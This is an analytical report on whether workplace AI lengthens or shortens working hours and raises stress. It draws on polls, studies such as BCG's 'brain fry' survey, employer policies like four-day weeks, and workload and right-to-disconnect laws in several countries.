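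Monitoring meant to protect workers from longer days may lengthen them. Jiang and colleagues studied jobs that people could do remotely when the pandemic began in 2020. Working hours rose more in jobs with greater exposure to AI monitoring technology, especially the kinds that direct and evaluate workers. The researchers' explanation is that employers who can observe effort more accurately can reward it more closely, so people work harder. They measured exposure by occupation rather than by whether a particular employer monitored its staff, so the link is only suggestive. Still, workers who think that finishing early will look bad have a reason to stay logged in, and the logs will then also overstate their workload.

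Researchers have collected useful data without reading anyone's messages. Dillon and colleagues saw when people used email but not what they wrote. The software company in the study by He and colleagues supplied anonymised records and took no part in the analysis. An employer could ask someone outside the management chain to hold the data and report only team totals. Totals give less privacy in a team of five, where a rise in evening work may be easy to trace to one person.

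A diary intrudes less on staff privacy than a work log. For one ordinary week each quarter, staff could note their hours, the time they spent checking AI output, and any tasks they would not have done a year earlier, then submit the figures anonymously. The results would be less precise than a log's, and the busiest people might not find time to fill in the diary. But staff can record why they were working at nine in the evening, and they can see exactly what they are handing over.

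## Surveys of workload, strain and burnout

Work logs can't show how hard the work felt or whether people had recovered by the next morning, so pollsters have asked them directly. In an October 2026 poll, 46% of American AI users said they faced higher expectations at work. A month later, a software company reported that 43% of British directors and senior managers thought AI had shortened their day. Both results can be right despite the apparent conflict, because the pollsters asked different people different questions.

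### Busier, longer and burned out

An editor who used to revise ten articles in a 40-hour week might now be busier because she checks 30 AI-written drafts in the same time. If she starts taking drafts home and works 45 hours, she may still like the job and sleep well. Months of this might burn her out, and cutting her week to 35 hours might not cure the burnout quickly.

If a pollster asks her only whether her workload has increased, she will say yes in all these situations. Burnout researchers normally ask several questions about exhaustion, detachment and effectiveness, while a business poll such as DHR Global's may count even mild cases.

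The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports how many additional hours people who had used AI at work in the previous week said they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours, 15% said three to four and another 15% said more. The Bureau describes some of these answers as AI having "cut their workload", but the question covered only time saved. Someone who saved three hours and spent them on a colleague's project would give the same answer as someone who worked three hours less.

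### Polls on workload

In February 2026, a website that offers résumé templates surveyed 1,250 American office workers. Of these, 31% said their workload had increased since their employer introduced AI, and 16% said it had decreased. A third of those with more work, or about 10% of the whole sample, said they now had to do twice as much as before. In the same survey, 45% said managers explicitly mentioned AI when assigning additional work. At the company Ye studied, by contrast, people had begun taking on more without such an instruction.

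Hubstaff, which sells time-tracking software, commissioned the October poll. According to EconoTimes' *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (2026), 46% of AI users said they had to handle more after they started using it, and 5% reported a decrease. The 46% excludes the 21% of respondents who did not use AI. If none of them faced higher expectations because of AI, the figure for the whole sample would be about 36%, closer to the 31% in the February survey.

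Surveys also tend to find more people reporting higher expectations than heavier workloads. In the February survey, 59% said AI had increased the pressure to perform, nearly twice as many as reported more work. Business Quarter's *AI workloads intensify pressure across hybrid workplaces* (2026) reports that 57% of British workers surveyed by Owl Labs, a maker of video-conferencing equipment, said AI had raised expectations of their output. Some of these people may only feel that their employer is watching them more closely, but a manager could easily mistake the percentages for the share of staff with too much to do.

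Hubstaff's *AI Is Saving Employees Time* (2026) reported that the saved time was not bringing employees relief, but its own poll results were more mixed. When asked how they used the time, 26% of respondents mentioned extra tasks, 39% said they finished work earlier and 15% noticed little difference. "Finished work earlier" could mean ending the workday sooner or completing one task and starting another, so the 39% may not all have gained free time. Still, only about a quarter clearly described new tasks filling the time that AI saved.

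The poll more strongly supports the Berkeley researchers' observation that AI users pass work to their colleagues. At least once a month, 53% of AI users received AI-assisted work that needed substantial correction, and 45% spent an hour or more each week reviewing or fixing such work. A 2026 poll by JUST Capital, a nonprofit that surveys Americans about corporate behaviour, had similar results. *34% of Workers Say AI Has Increased Their Workload* attributes most of the increase to managing and checking AI output. Yet 88% of workers who said AI had changed their job called the change positive. People may well accept some extra checking in return for a more interesting job, as the enthusiasm in Ye's interviews suggests.

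The best available estimate of task expansion comes from a survey by the research institute Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos. The National CIO Review's *Workplace AI Growth Continues Despite Limited System Change* reports that 21% of employed people who used AI for work had taken on new tasks they would not have done without it, while 27% said AI had replaced some of their tasks. The pollsters drew their sample from an online panel recruited by postal address, so people could not volunteer because the subject interested them. If the answers are accurate, task expansion is common but affects a minority of AI users.

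Jabra, which makes headsets and meeting-room equipment, published a far larger number. Tilo (2026), in *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds*, reports that 85% of Jabra's respondents were doing more of at least one type of work than a year earlier, while 35% said some part of their work had shrunk. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents reported both. A person who spends two more hours on analysis and two fewer on administration counts toward the 85%, even though their total work is unchanged. The question also covered any changes unrelated to AI.

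Jabra's results are relevant to human grounding. Among frequent AI users, 64% collaborated more with colleagues than a year earlier, compared with 25% of those who used AI less often. This weakens the concern that AI makes work solitary, though meeting to fix a colleague's faulty draft would also count as collaboration.

The table sets out who answered each poll and what the main question covered.

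| Sponsor | Date | Respondents | Subject of the main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé-template website | February 2026 | 1,250 full-time US corporate workers who spend much of their time at a computer | Change in workload since AI arrived |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | March 2026 | 2,021 US adults, of whom only some used AI for work | Tasks that AI replaced or led people to take on |
| JUST Capital | 2026 | US workers, number not given | Change in workload since the company started using AI |
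| Owl Labs | Published September 2026 | UK workers | Whether AI had raised output expectations |
| Hubstaff | October 2026 | 1,068 full-time US workers in computer-based jobs, aged 18 to 64 | Change in expectations since starting to use AI |
| Jabra | Published October 2026 | More than 6,000 knowledge workers worldwide | Time spent on each type of work compared with a year earlier |

Hubstaff and the résumé website both used the online platform Pollfish. Hubstaff did not weight its results, so they overrepresent any group that was more willing to respond.

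### "AI brain fry"

In January 2026, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies about mental strain. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) call the problem they found "brain fry". They define it as mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity", according to Human Resources Director's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees*. Respondents described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and slower decisions.

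Among people who used AI at work, 14% had experienced "brain fry." Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that the question was whether they had *ever* experienced it, so the figure counts someone who felt it once the same as someone who feels it every day. Brain fry is also distinct from burnout. The summary of the Harvard Business Review article notes that some patterns of AI use cause fatigue while others can help reduce burnout. An employee might be glad to hand over expense reports and still feel drained after an afternoon of supervising three agents.

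Supervising AI seems to be the most tiring part of using it. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'AI brain fry' is real* that workers whose use of AI required a lot of oversight expended 14% more mental effort and reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. People overseeing several agents were among those most at risk. Bedard told Axios that BCG began the research partly because it saw the problem in high performers, which fits Ye's account of eager employees who felt the strain only later.

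In the most widely repeated result, people who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but among those who used four or more it "plummeted", in Rogelberg's word. Neither Rogelberg nor Burleigh gives the size of the drop. People rated their own productivity, and those using the most tools may simply have had the most complicated jobs. A limit of three tools would also treat a grammar checker the same as an agent that can change a customer database. Managers would do better to ask how much output each person has to check.

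BCG found that 34% of workers with brain fry intended to leave their company, compared with 25% of the rest. That is good reason for employers to take the complaint seriously, but the survey does not show that brain fry makes people quit, because employees who already dislike their job may find every part of it more tiring.

#### BCG's advice and Berkeley's

Bedard agrees with Ranganathan and Ye that employers should keep AI and change how people work with it. She told Rogelberg that too many companies simply add AI to employees' existing duties. She wants them to redesign roles instead, and to train staff in planning and setting priorities. Redesigning a role can include removing tasks, which none of Ye's three measures does directly. Workers whose managers provided training and support reported less brain fry, though those managers may also have been better at keeping workloads reasonable.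 BCG sells advice on reorganising companies around AI, so it has a financial interest in recommending that they redesign roles.

Rogelberg writes that the Berkeley researchers want employees to confine AI activities to a specific block of the day. Ye's own recommendation is narrower, to group non-urgent updates. Batching could be a problem if overseeing AI is what exhausts people, because two solid hours of checking might tire them more than the same checking spread over the day, even with fewer interruptions. A team could avoid this by reducing the amount of output that needs a human check and then reviewing the rest in short blocks.

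Incentives can undermine either set of recommendations. According to Harvard Business Review, some firms reward employees for how many tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) they use. Meta counts lines of AI-generated code when it evaluates engineers. An engineer who turns down an unnecessary feature after an intentional pause would score worse on both measures.

### Evidence of lower stress

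Koch and Lodefalk (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Stress*, found that workers in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to report rising stress. They used the 2012 and 2018 rounds of a representative German telephone survey, each with about 20,000 workers. Interviewers asked whether "stress and work pressure" had increased, stayed the same or decreased over the previous two years. The share reporting an increase fell from 48% in 2012 to 42% in 2018.

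The survey did not ask people whether they used AI. Koch and Lodefalk estimated exposure by comparing progress in AI with the abilities that each of 115 occupations requires. They also accounted for pay, education, industry and other differences. The link appeared only in firms that had recently adopted new technology, which makes it more plausible that technology contributed to it.

The study measures changes in stress, so a worker whose stress was already severe and stayed that way counts as having no increase. Only 5% or 6% of respondents in each round said their stress had fallen. The study therefore supports the claim that pressure grew for fewer people in exposed jobs, but provides weaker evidence on whether AI made anyone's work relaxing.

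In the German data, AI was clearly linked to lower stress only among people who often had to perform new tasks, and the link was stronger among those who had many different tasks. This is awkward for the Berkeley account, because new tasks and multitasking were sources of strain at the company Ye studied. But the German data predate ChatGPT, and the AI of 2018 could not help a product manager start writing code over lunch. In *AI reduces stress in work with multiple or new tasks*, Lodefalk told Elisson that the result might still hold for generative AI, although people in monotonous jobs could face more stress.

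More recent Finnish research points the other way. In *AI and Stress*, Dang and Huynh (2026) compared AI users with non-users who had similar measured characteristics. They estimate that using AI raised the probability of reporting stress by 4.4 percentage points, or about a quarter, which implies a rise from roughly 17% to 22%. The comparison accounts only for differences measured in the data, so the estimate could still be too high.

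Selection can also make AI look better than it is. In 2025 data from ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, only 11% of daily AI users were overloaded, and frequent users were less stressed overall. AI may have helped them, but people who are already swamped may also have no time to learn a new tool, which would leave calmer employees as its most regular users. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), a report for the polling company Gallup, found that most frequent users noticed no change in mental effort, though they said they spent less time searching and writing. Together with BCG's 14%, these results suggest that severe strain affects a minority of users.

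Koch and Lodefalk cite a survey of more than 10,000 workers in Japan, in which Yamamoto found that those working with AI were more satisfied but also more stressed, and that their tasks were harder and less routine.

### Managers and other staff

The main evidence that AI shortens the working day is a survey from monday.com, which sells work management software, and it covers only directors and senior managers. According to Business Quarter's *AI reshapes management workloads and employee assessments* (2026), Nielsen questioned 1,701 of them in seven countries in April 2026, all at organisations with at least 500 employees. Of the groups reported, the 350 British respondents were the most positive, with 43% saying that AI had reduced their daily working time, compared with 40% in the United States, 38% in Australia and 29% in France. These figures are based on managers' own estimates rather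 than logged hours.

Even these managers described some new burdens. Ingham (2026) reports in *AI has cut daily working time* that 44% of the British managers spent more time and effort reviewing and guiding their team's output. He also reports that 54% of them were tired by repeatedly deciding when to use AI, and 55% said that finding and testing worthwhile uses took more effort than it saved.

Surveys that include several levels of staff suggest that senior people generally get more out of AI. In Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, 21% of leaders said AI had an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13% of employees who manage nobody. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 for *AI and Time at Work* and found that time savings rose steeply with seniority and income. The 9% of workers who reported saving eight or more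 hours a week accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

Strain follows the opposite pattern. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports brain fry among around 9% of people in management and leadership, 18% in software development and 26% in marketing. At most 208 people in the BCG sample reported brain fry, so the figure for each occupation may depend on a few dozen answers. Dang and Huynh's result is more telling, because they found the added stress mainly among men, union members and employees who did not supervise anyone.

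Leaders' heavier use of AI probably explains part of the gap. Gallup found that 51% of leaders used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 26% of employees without management duties. The type of work matters too, because AI is good at the status updates and emails that take up a director's morning. 60% of the British managers said it had reduced such administration. A director can also save time by handing an AI-written plan to someone else to check, who may then have to work later.

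This becomes a workload problem when managers generalise from their own experience. In the monday.com survey, 83% of the British managers said that speed of output had become more important in evaluating employees. Suppose a director saves an hour a day on email and assumes that the engineers do too. She brings a deadline forward, but the engineers have been spending that hour repairing prototypes from the design team. She has unintentionally increased their workload, and she finds their complaints harder to believe because her own day is shorter.

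None of these surveys matched managers with their own staff, so they can't show how often this happens. A company can check by asking directors, team leaders and other employees the same questions about hours, workload and exhaustion, then comparing the answers by level. The answer options should present "decreased" as prominently as "increased".

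## What employers have tried and whether norms are enough

Ten months after Ranganathan and Ye proposed an AI practice, no employer appears to have publicly reported adopting all of it. None seems to have reported protecting focus time because of AI either, though some may do so without announcing it. In published cases, a few employers have written rules for AI-generated text, and a few have shortened the working week or limited how much each person takes on. Most of those that reduced hours or workloads did so for reasons other than AI.

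### Rules for AI-written text

In June 2026, Alpert published a policy she had written for engineers at the software company Clay after noticing that colleagues were sharing documents that were too long and did not always make sense (Alpert, 2026, *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text*). By August, the company had extended the policy to all staff and to job applicants (Alpert, 2026, *Why Clay Has an AI Writing Policy*).

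Clay's employees may use AI to brainstorm, draft and proofread, but they must stand behind every sentence they share. They should spend more time writing a document than their colleagues will spend reading it. Anyone who turns a short prompt into a long text should consider sending the prompt instead. Employees may quote AI output word for word if they label it.

This policy directly addresses the work that AI users pass to others. Suppose an employee generates a project plan in five minutes and eight colleagues each spend 15 minutes reading it, for a total of two hours. If the employee spends another half hour halving the plan's length, the colleagues save a combined hour. A similar rule for code could require a designer to explain every part of a prototype before asking an engineer to review it. That would reduce the engineer's repair work and might make the designer reconsider whether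 to start.

Alpert says people inside and outside the company welcomed the change, but gives no figures for document length or reading time before and after it.

Other companies have chosen gentler methods. Atlassian's *How should we use AI to write?* presents the software company's guidelines as aspirations, not rigid rules. A group of its writers discussed the guidelines, then tried them out on the marketing department, and the company plans to revisit them every three months. The training company Skillsoft teaches employees to use AI more for feedback than for ghostwriting emails, according to HR Brew (2026). Its chief people officer had not yet seen a problem with "workslop", poor AI-generated work that others have to fix, so the training is mainly a precaution. Neither company appears to have published measured results.

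### Shorter weeks and a limit on clients

The clearest case of an employer giving time back in connection with AI is Convictional, a software startup with only 12 employees. Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025) reports that the company moved them to a four-day week at full pay in June 2025, with one person on call each week. One engineer said he was amazed at how much faster he could work with AI. But the chief executive, Roger Kirkness, had a reason beyond the hours saved. He said that AI speeds up coding more than creative thinking, and he wanted people rested enough to think. The company does not seem to have published any measurements.

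Brick Media, a social media agency in Florida, has gone further than Ye's three measures by limiting the amount of work itself. *A CEO gave his employees Fridays off* (Lin, 2026) reports that the agency's staff have worked four nine-hour days a week since 2023, without a pay cut. Each social media manager handles at most seven clients, and the agency hires someone as employees approach that limit. AI did not prompt the change.

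Brick supplied its own results. Revenue grew by about 160% in three years, and the workforce rose from 15 to 25. Six people resigned in 2022, two each in 2023 and 2024, three in 2025 and none in 2026 through early November. These are small numbers, and founder Jake Kurtz does not claim that the schedule alone explains the growth. Profit margins stayed about the same because the payroll grew with revenue. An owner may accept flat margins more readily than outside investors would.

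The limit also applies to the number of clients but not to the work each one requires. If AI made it easy to produce three times as many posts per client, seven clients could take far more than 36 hours.

Safeguard Global, a workforce management company with about 1,000 remote employees, abandoned its four-day week. According to Fortune's *Safeguard Global's four-day workweek looked like a win* (2026), some staff worked longer hours from Monday to Thursday and burned out, while others secretly worked on Fridays. Some who took Fridays off felt they were falling behind. The company now lets people choose their hours and judges each person by three outcomes based on their role. The chief executive, Bjorn Reynolds, based the change on employee feedback, but the article gives no figures for workload or burnout under either system.

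Larger trials have had better results. Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, cites a six-month trial in which more than 900 workers at 33 businesses received full pay for 80% of their usual hours. Workers reported less burnout and fatigue, and 97% wanted to continue. Dolan (2025), in *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health*, reports that in another trial, better sleep and feeling more able to do the job explained much of the benefit. Businesses that volunteer for such trials probably expect them to succeed, so others might do less well.

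Schawbel also cites Microsoft Japan, which reported a 40% rise in productivity after it introduced a four-day week. The company capped meetings at 30 minutes and five people at the same time, so it's unclear how much the day off contributed. The combination is still interesting because it paired a limit on hours with norms about how people spent them.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has urged employers to try four-day weeks without cutting pay, according to Allwork.Space's *OpenAI Urges U.S. Employers and Policymakers to Adopt Four-Day Weeks* (2026). This was a proposal to other companies and did not describe OpenAI's own practice.

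### Why norms may be too weak

The main objection to Ranganathan and Ye's advice is that a company can adopt every norm they suggest and still reward people for doing more. Tech Brew doubted that employers would slow down by choice. Paul Roetzer, who runs the AI education company SmarterX, argues in its *New Research Confirms AI Is Making You Work More, Not Less* that productivity gains turn into higher expectations unless a company decides to give employees time back.

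Roetzer points to the "rule of 40", under which a software company's annual growth and operating margin, in per cent, should add up to at least 40. He says the expected total is now 60 or 70. A company with 20% growth and a 20% margin meets the old standard. To reach 60 without growing faster, it would need a 40% margin, so it would have to cut its costs from 80 cents per dollar of revenue to 60. A manager under that pressure will find it hard to let people go home early when AI has finished their work. Roetzer gave no data on how many companies face the higher standard.

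Competition between firms has a similar effect. Schawbel quotes Mark Dixon, chief executive of the office-space company IWG, who argues that businesses can't afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours and can't pass the cost on to customers. Brick's experience partly counters this, since the agency paid for shorter hours and kept its margins. But it was growing quickly, and a company with shrinking sales would be less able to hire.

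Employees also compete to keep up with one another's AI-assisted pace, as *AI Has Created A Workplace Arms Race* (Ascott, 2026) describes. Appraisals can add to the pressure. Ingham reports that 87% of the British directors in the monday.com survey now consider AI prompting when they assess staff. An employee who expects such an appraisal, or fears redundancy, has a reason to keep prompting through a focus window.

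Workers sometimes keep the time that AI saves them. In *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks*, Royle describes research by the video-conferencing company Zoom in which workers gained about 30 minutes a day and used it for errands or exercise. But the headline describes them as "sneaking" to gym classes. If people hide the time they save, their colleagues can't openly do the same, and they may lose that time once a manager finds out.

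### The reply from the Berkeley study

Ranganathan and Ye have a good answer to part of this. They wrote, in a passage Counts quotes from the magazine article, that employees did more "often without being asked to do so". Freezing everyone's targets would not have stopped a product manager from writing code, because she had no target for code. The company would still have needed a shared understanding of when to stop.

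Two examples support this reply. Safeguard Global gave people Fridays off, and some worked anyway. Roetzer took an hour off on a work trip for the gym and the pool, then spent three hours building a measurement tool with AI. He is the founder and chief executive, so probably nobody told him to.

But employees may feel pressure to work more even when no one orders them to. They may notice who gets promoted and act accordingly, and the staff at Safeguard who took their Fridays off worried about falling behind those who did not. The word "often" also leaves room for cases in which someone did ask. The Berkeley study shows why lower targets might not be enough, but it does not show that norms would work while targets keep rising. An employer probably needs both a limit on the work and norms that encourage people to respect it.

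### Limits, targets and more staff

Stronger measures target the amount of work. The table applies them to the hypothetical employee who uses AI to go from six tasks a day to nine.

| Measure | Effect on the three extra tasks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workload limit | The employee stops at six or seven | Tasks vary in size |
| Adjusted targets | The extra tasks earn no credit | Some people will do them anyway |
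| More staff | A colleague takes them over | Higher payroll |
| Union agreement | Staff help decide the limit | Depends on bargaining power |
| Workload law | The employer must act if overload persists | Overload is hard to measure |
| Right to disconnect | Little, unless they arrive after hours | Usually concerns contact, not workload |

A workload limit is the simplest measure for staff to understand, and it lets them decline extra work by citing a rule instead of relying on their own courage. It suits jobs with countable units, such as clients or support cases. Counting features would work poorly for a software team, because one may take an hour and another a month. The team could instead limit how many projects each person has open, which would also reduce multitasking.

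Adjusted targets help only if they stop rewarding quantity alone. At Safeguard, the outcomes for a customer service representative might be account growth, customer satisfaction and points of failure. The last two reward careful work, but account growth has no upper limit. Someone who uses AI to handle twice as many accounts will still look twice as good on that measure.

Hiring can cost less than it seems, because AI still saves labour after a company adds staff to reduce workloads. If ten employees each do nine tasks a day, at 50 minutes per task including checking, they work 4,500 minutes in total. Bringing everyone back to 360 minutes would take the equivalent of 12.5 people, or 2.5 more than the company has. Without AI, the same 90 tasks would take 15. The company could therefore give up the gain that came from longer days and still have a smaller payroll than it would need without AI.

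### Bargaining over digital tools

A union can ask for such a split on behalf of people who would hesitate to ask alone. In France, it can build on existing law. The text reproduced by French Business Law makes the right to disconnect, and company measures to regulate the use of digital tools, matters for negotiation, in order to protect rest, leave and private life. If the two sides fail to agree, the employer must draw up a charter after consulting the works council, and provide training in reasonable use of the tools.

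DREETS Centre-Val de Loire (2022), a regional office of the French labour administration, suggests that an agreement could bar the company from contacting staff between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. It also recommends discussing workload. Negotiators could extend the contact ban to AI, for example by agreeing that AI agents hold their results overnight.

Bargaining requires an employer to raise the subject before the tools arrive, and many do not. Unionen's *Arbetsmiljöbarometern 2023* (2023), a Swedish white-collar union's survey of safety representatives, found that only 13% of employers consulted on major digital changes. The survey was done before most workplaces had AI agents, but it suggests that staff often have little say in how new technology changes their jobs, even in a country with strong unions.

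### What the law requires

Sweden has binding rules on workload that apply to every employer. *Planering och organisering av arbetsmiljöarbete* (2023), issued by Arbetsmiljöverket, the country's work environment authority, defines a workload as unhealthy when the demands of the work exceed the resources more than temporarily, the imbalance lasts a long time, and people have too little opportunity to recover. A year of nine-task days without proper breaks might meet that definition, unlike a hard week before a launch.

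The employer must make sure that the tasks it assigns do not cause such a workload, which means matching resources to demands. It must also make sure that employees know:

- which tasks they are to do and what result they should achieve
- whether they have to do the work in a particular way
- which tasks come first when there isn't time for all of them
- whom they can ask for help.

The accompanying advice, which is not binding, suggests reducing the amount of work, changing priorities, allowing more recovery or adding staff.

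It is less clear how far the rules apply to work that people choose for themselves. The central duty concerns tasks the employer assigns, while the product managers in the Berkeley study chose to take on coding. The duty to tell people what their tasks are may help more. A Swedish employer that took it seriously would have to say whether coding was part of a product manager's job and, if so, what other work she should put aside to make time for it.

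Evidence that the rules improve health is weak. Arbetsmiljöverket's *Utvärdering av föreskrifterna om organisatorisk och social arbetsmiljö, del 2* (2023) evaluated an earlier version, in force from 2016. Employers and unions largely welcomed that version, but researchers found it difficult to see any connection with sick leave. Reports of work-related illness had fallen, though the authority could not attribute the fall to the rules. Many things affect sick leave across a country, so these findings do not prove that the rules failed. Employers also asked for help measuring whether demands exceeded resources, which a manager would also find difficult with AI.

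Australia's right to disconnect protects time off more specifically. According to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Right to disconnect*, employees may refuse to monitor, read or answer contact from their employer or a client outside working hours, unless the refusal is unreasonable. The right has applied to larger employers since August 2024 and small ones since August 2025. Employers may still send messages after hours, but must not stop employees from using the right to ignore them. Whether a refusal is reasonable depends on the reason for the contact, how disruptive it is, any extra pay, and the employee's role and family circumstances. If an employer and employee can't settle a dispute, the national workplace tribunal can make orders.

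This would help an employee whose manager expects answers about AI output at night, but not one who sends a prompt from the sofa when she has an idea, since nobody has contacted her. Luxembourg's law could reach further. Chambre des Métiers' *Le droit à la déconnexion* explains that companies whose staff use digital tools must have a disconnection scheme, including technical measures where appropriate. A company could switch off its AI tools overnight as one such measure, although some staff would probably turn to their personal accounts.

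The European Union may add its own rules. Existing EU law covers psychosocial risks, such as stress from excessive workloads, only implicitly, according to *Psychosocial risks at work* (EPRS, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service. The Parliament has since voted 413 to 210 to ask the European Commission for binding rules. In *Parliament Has Spoken*, Williams Jimenez (2026) writes that these rules would require employers to assess workload, working time and autonomy with workers' representatives and to act on what they find. The Commission has three months to respond and is already drafting a law on job quality.

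Erne (2026), in *Burnout*, reports that the Parliament also wants a stronger right to switch off and risk assessments before major reorganisations of work. These assessments could make employers consider workload before they introduce AI agents. Employer federations opposed any new legislation, so the final rules may be weaker or may not come at all. Erne also reports that the share of European workers exposed to high work intensity rose from 27% in 2015 to around 40% in 2021. That rise came before ChatGPT, so a law aimed only at AI would miss much of the problem.

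### Whether managers have time

Even the mild version of the advice needs someone to carry it out. In a survey of 521 senior leaders by Betterworks, which sells performance management software, more than 80% said the manager's role had grown over three years, and 47% said managers now led larger teams. *Managers face heavier workloads as AI adds pressure* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 78% also said they had managers overseeing people who used AI tools or agents. The respondents were directors or above, so many were describing the jobs of people below them.

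The average American manager now has 12 direct reports, according to MIT FutureTech's *The megamanager era* (2026). A weekly 15-minute conversation with each of them would take three hours, or 7.5% of a 40-hour week, before preparation or follow-up. A weekly 15-minute team meeting, plus a 15-minute conversation with each person once a month, would take just under an hour a week on average. The second arrangement gives people fewer chances to speak privately, and the manager may hear about a problem weeks later.

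Teams can keep their own review times for AI output without relying on their manager, and members can take turns raising the counterargument before a decision. But if a company adds check-ins to a manager's existing duties, it adds to the workload problem it is trying to solve. Betterworks recommends listing what has been added to managers' work in recent years and what, if anything, has been taken away. The Swedish rules go further, making it a duty to prevent unhealthy workloads for managers as well as their staff.

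Lack of authority may be a harder problem than lack of time. The Swedish evaluation found that restoring the balance between demands and resources often requires business decisions that a line manager can't make. A team leader may learn at a check-in that nine tasks a day are too many but have no power to hire, extend a deadline or turn down a client. Senior management could give team leaders some of that power, for example by letting them postpone non-urgent requests without approval when the team is over its limit.
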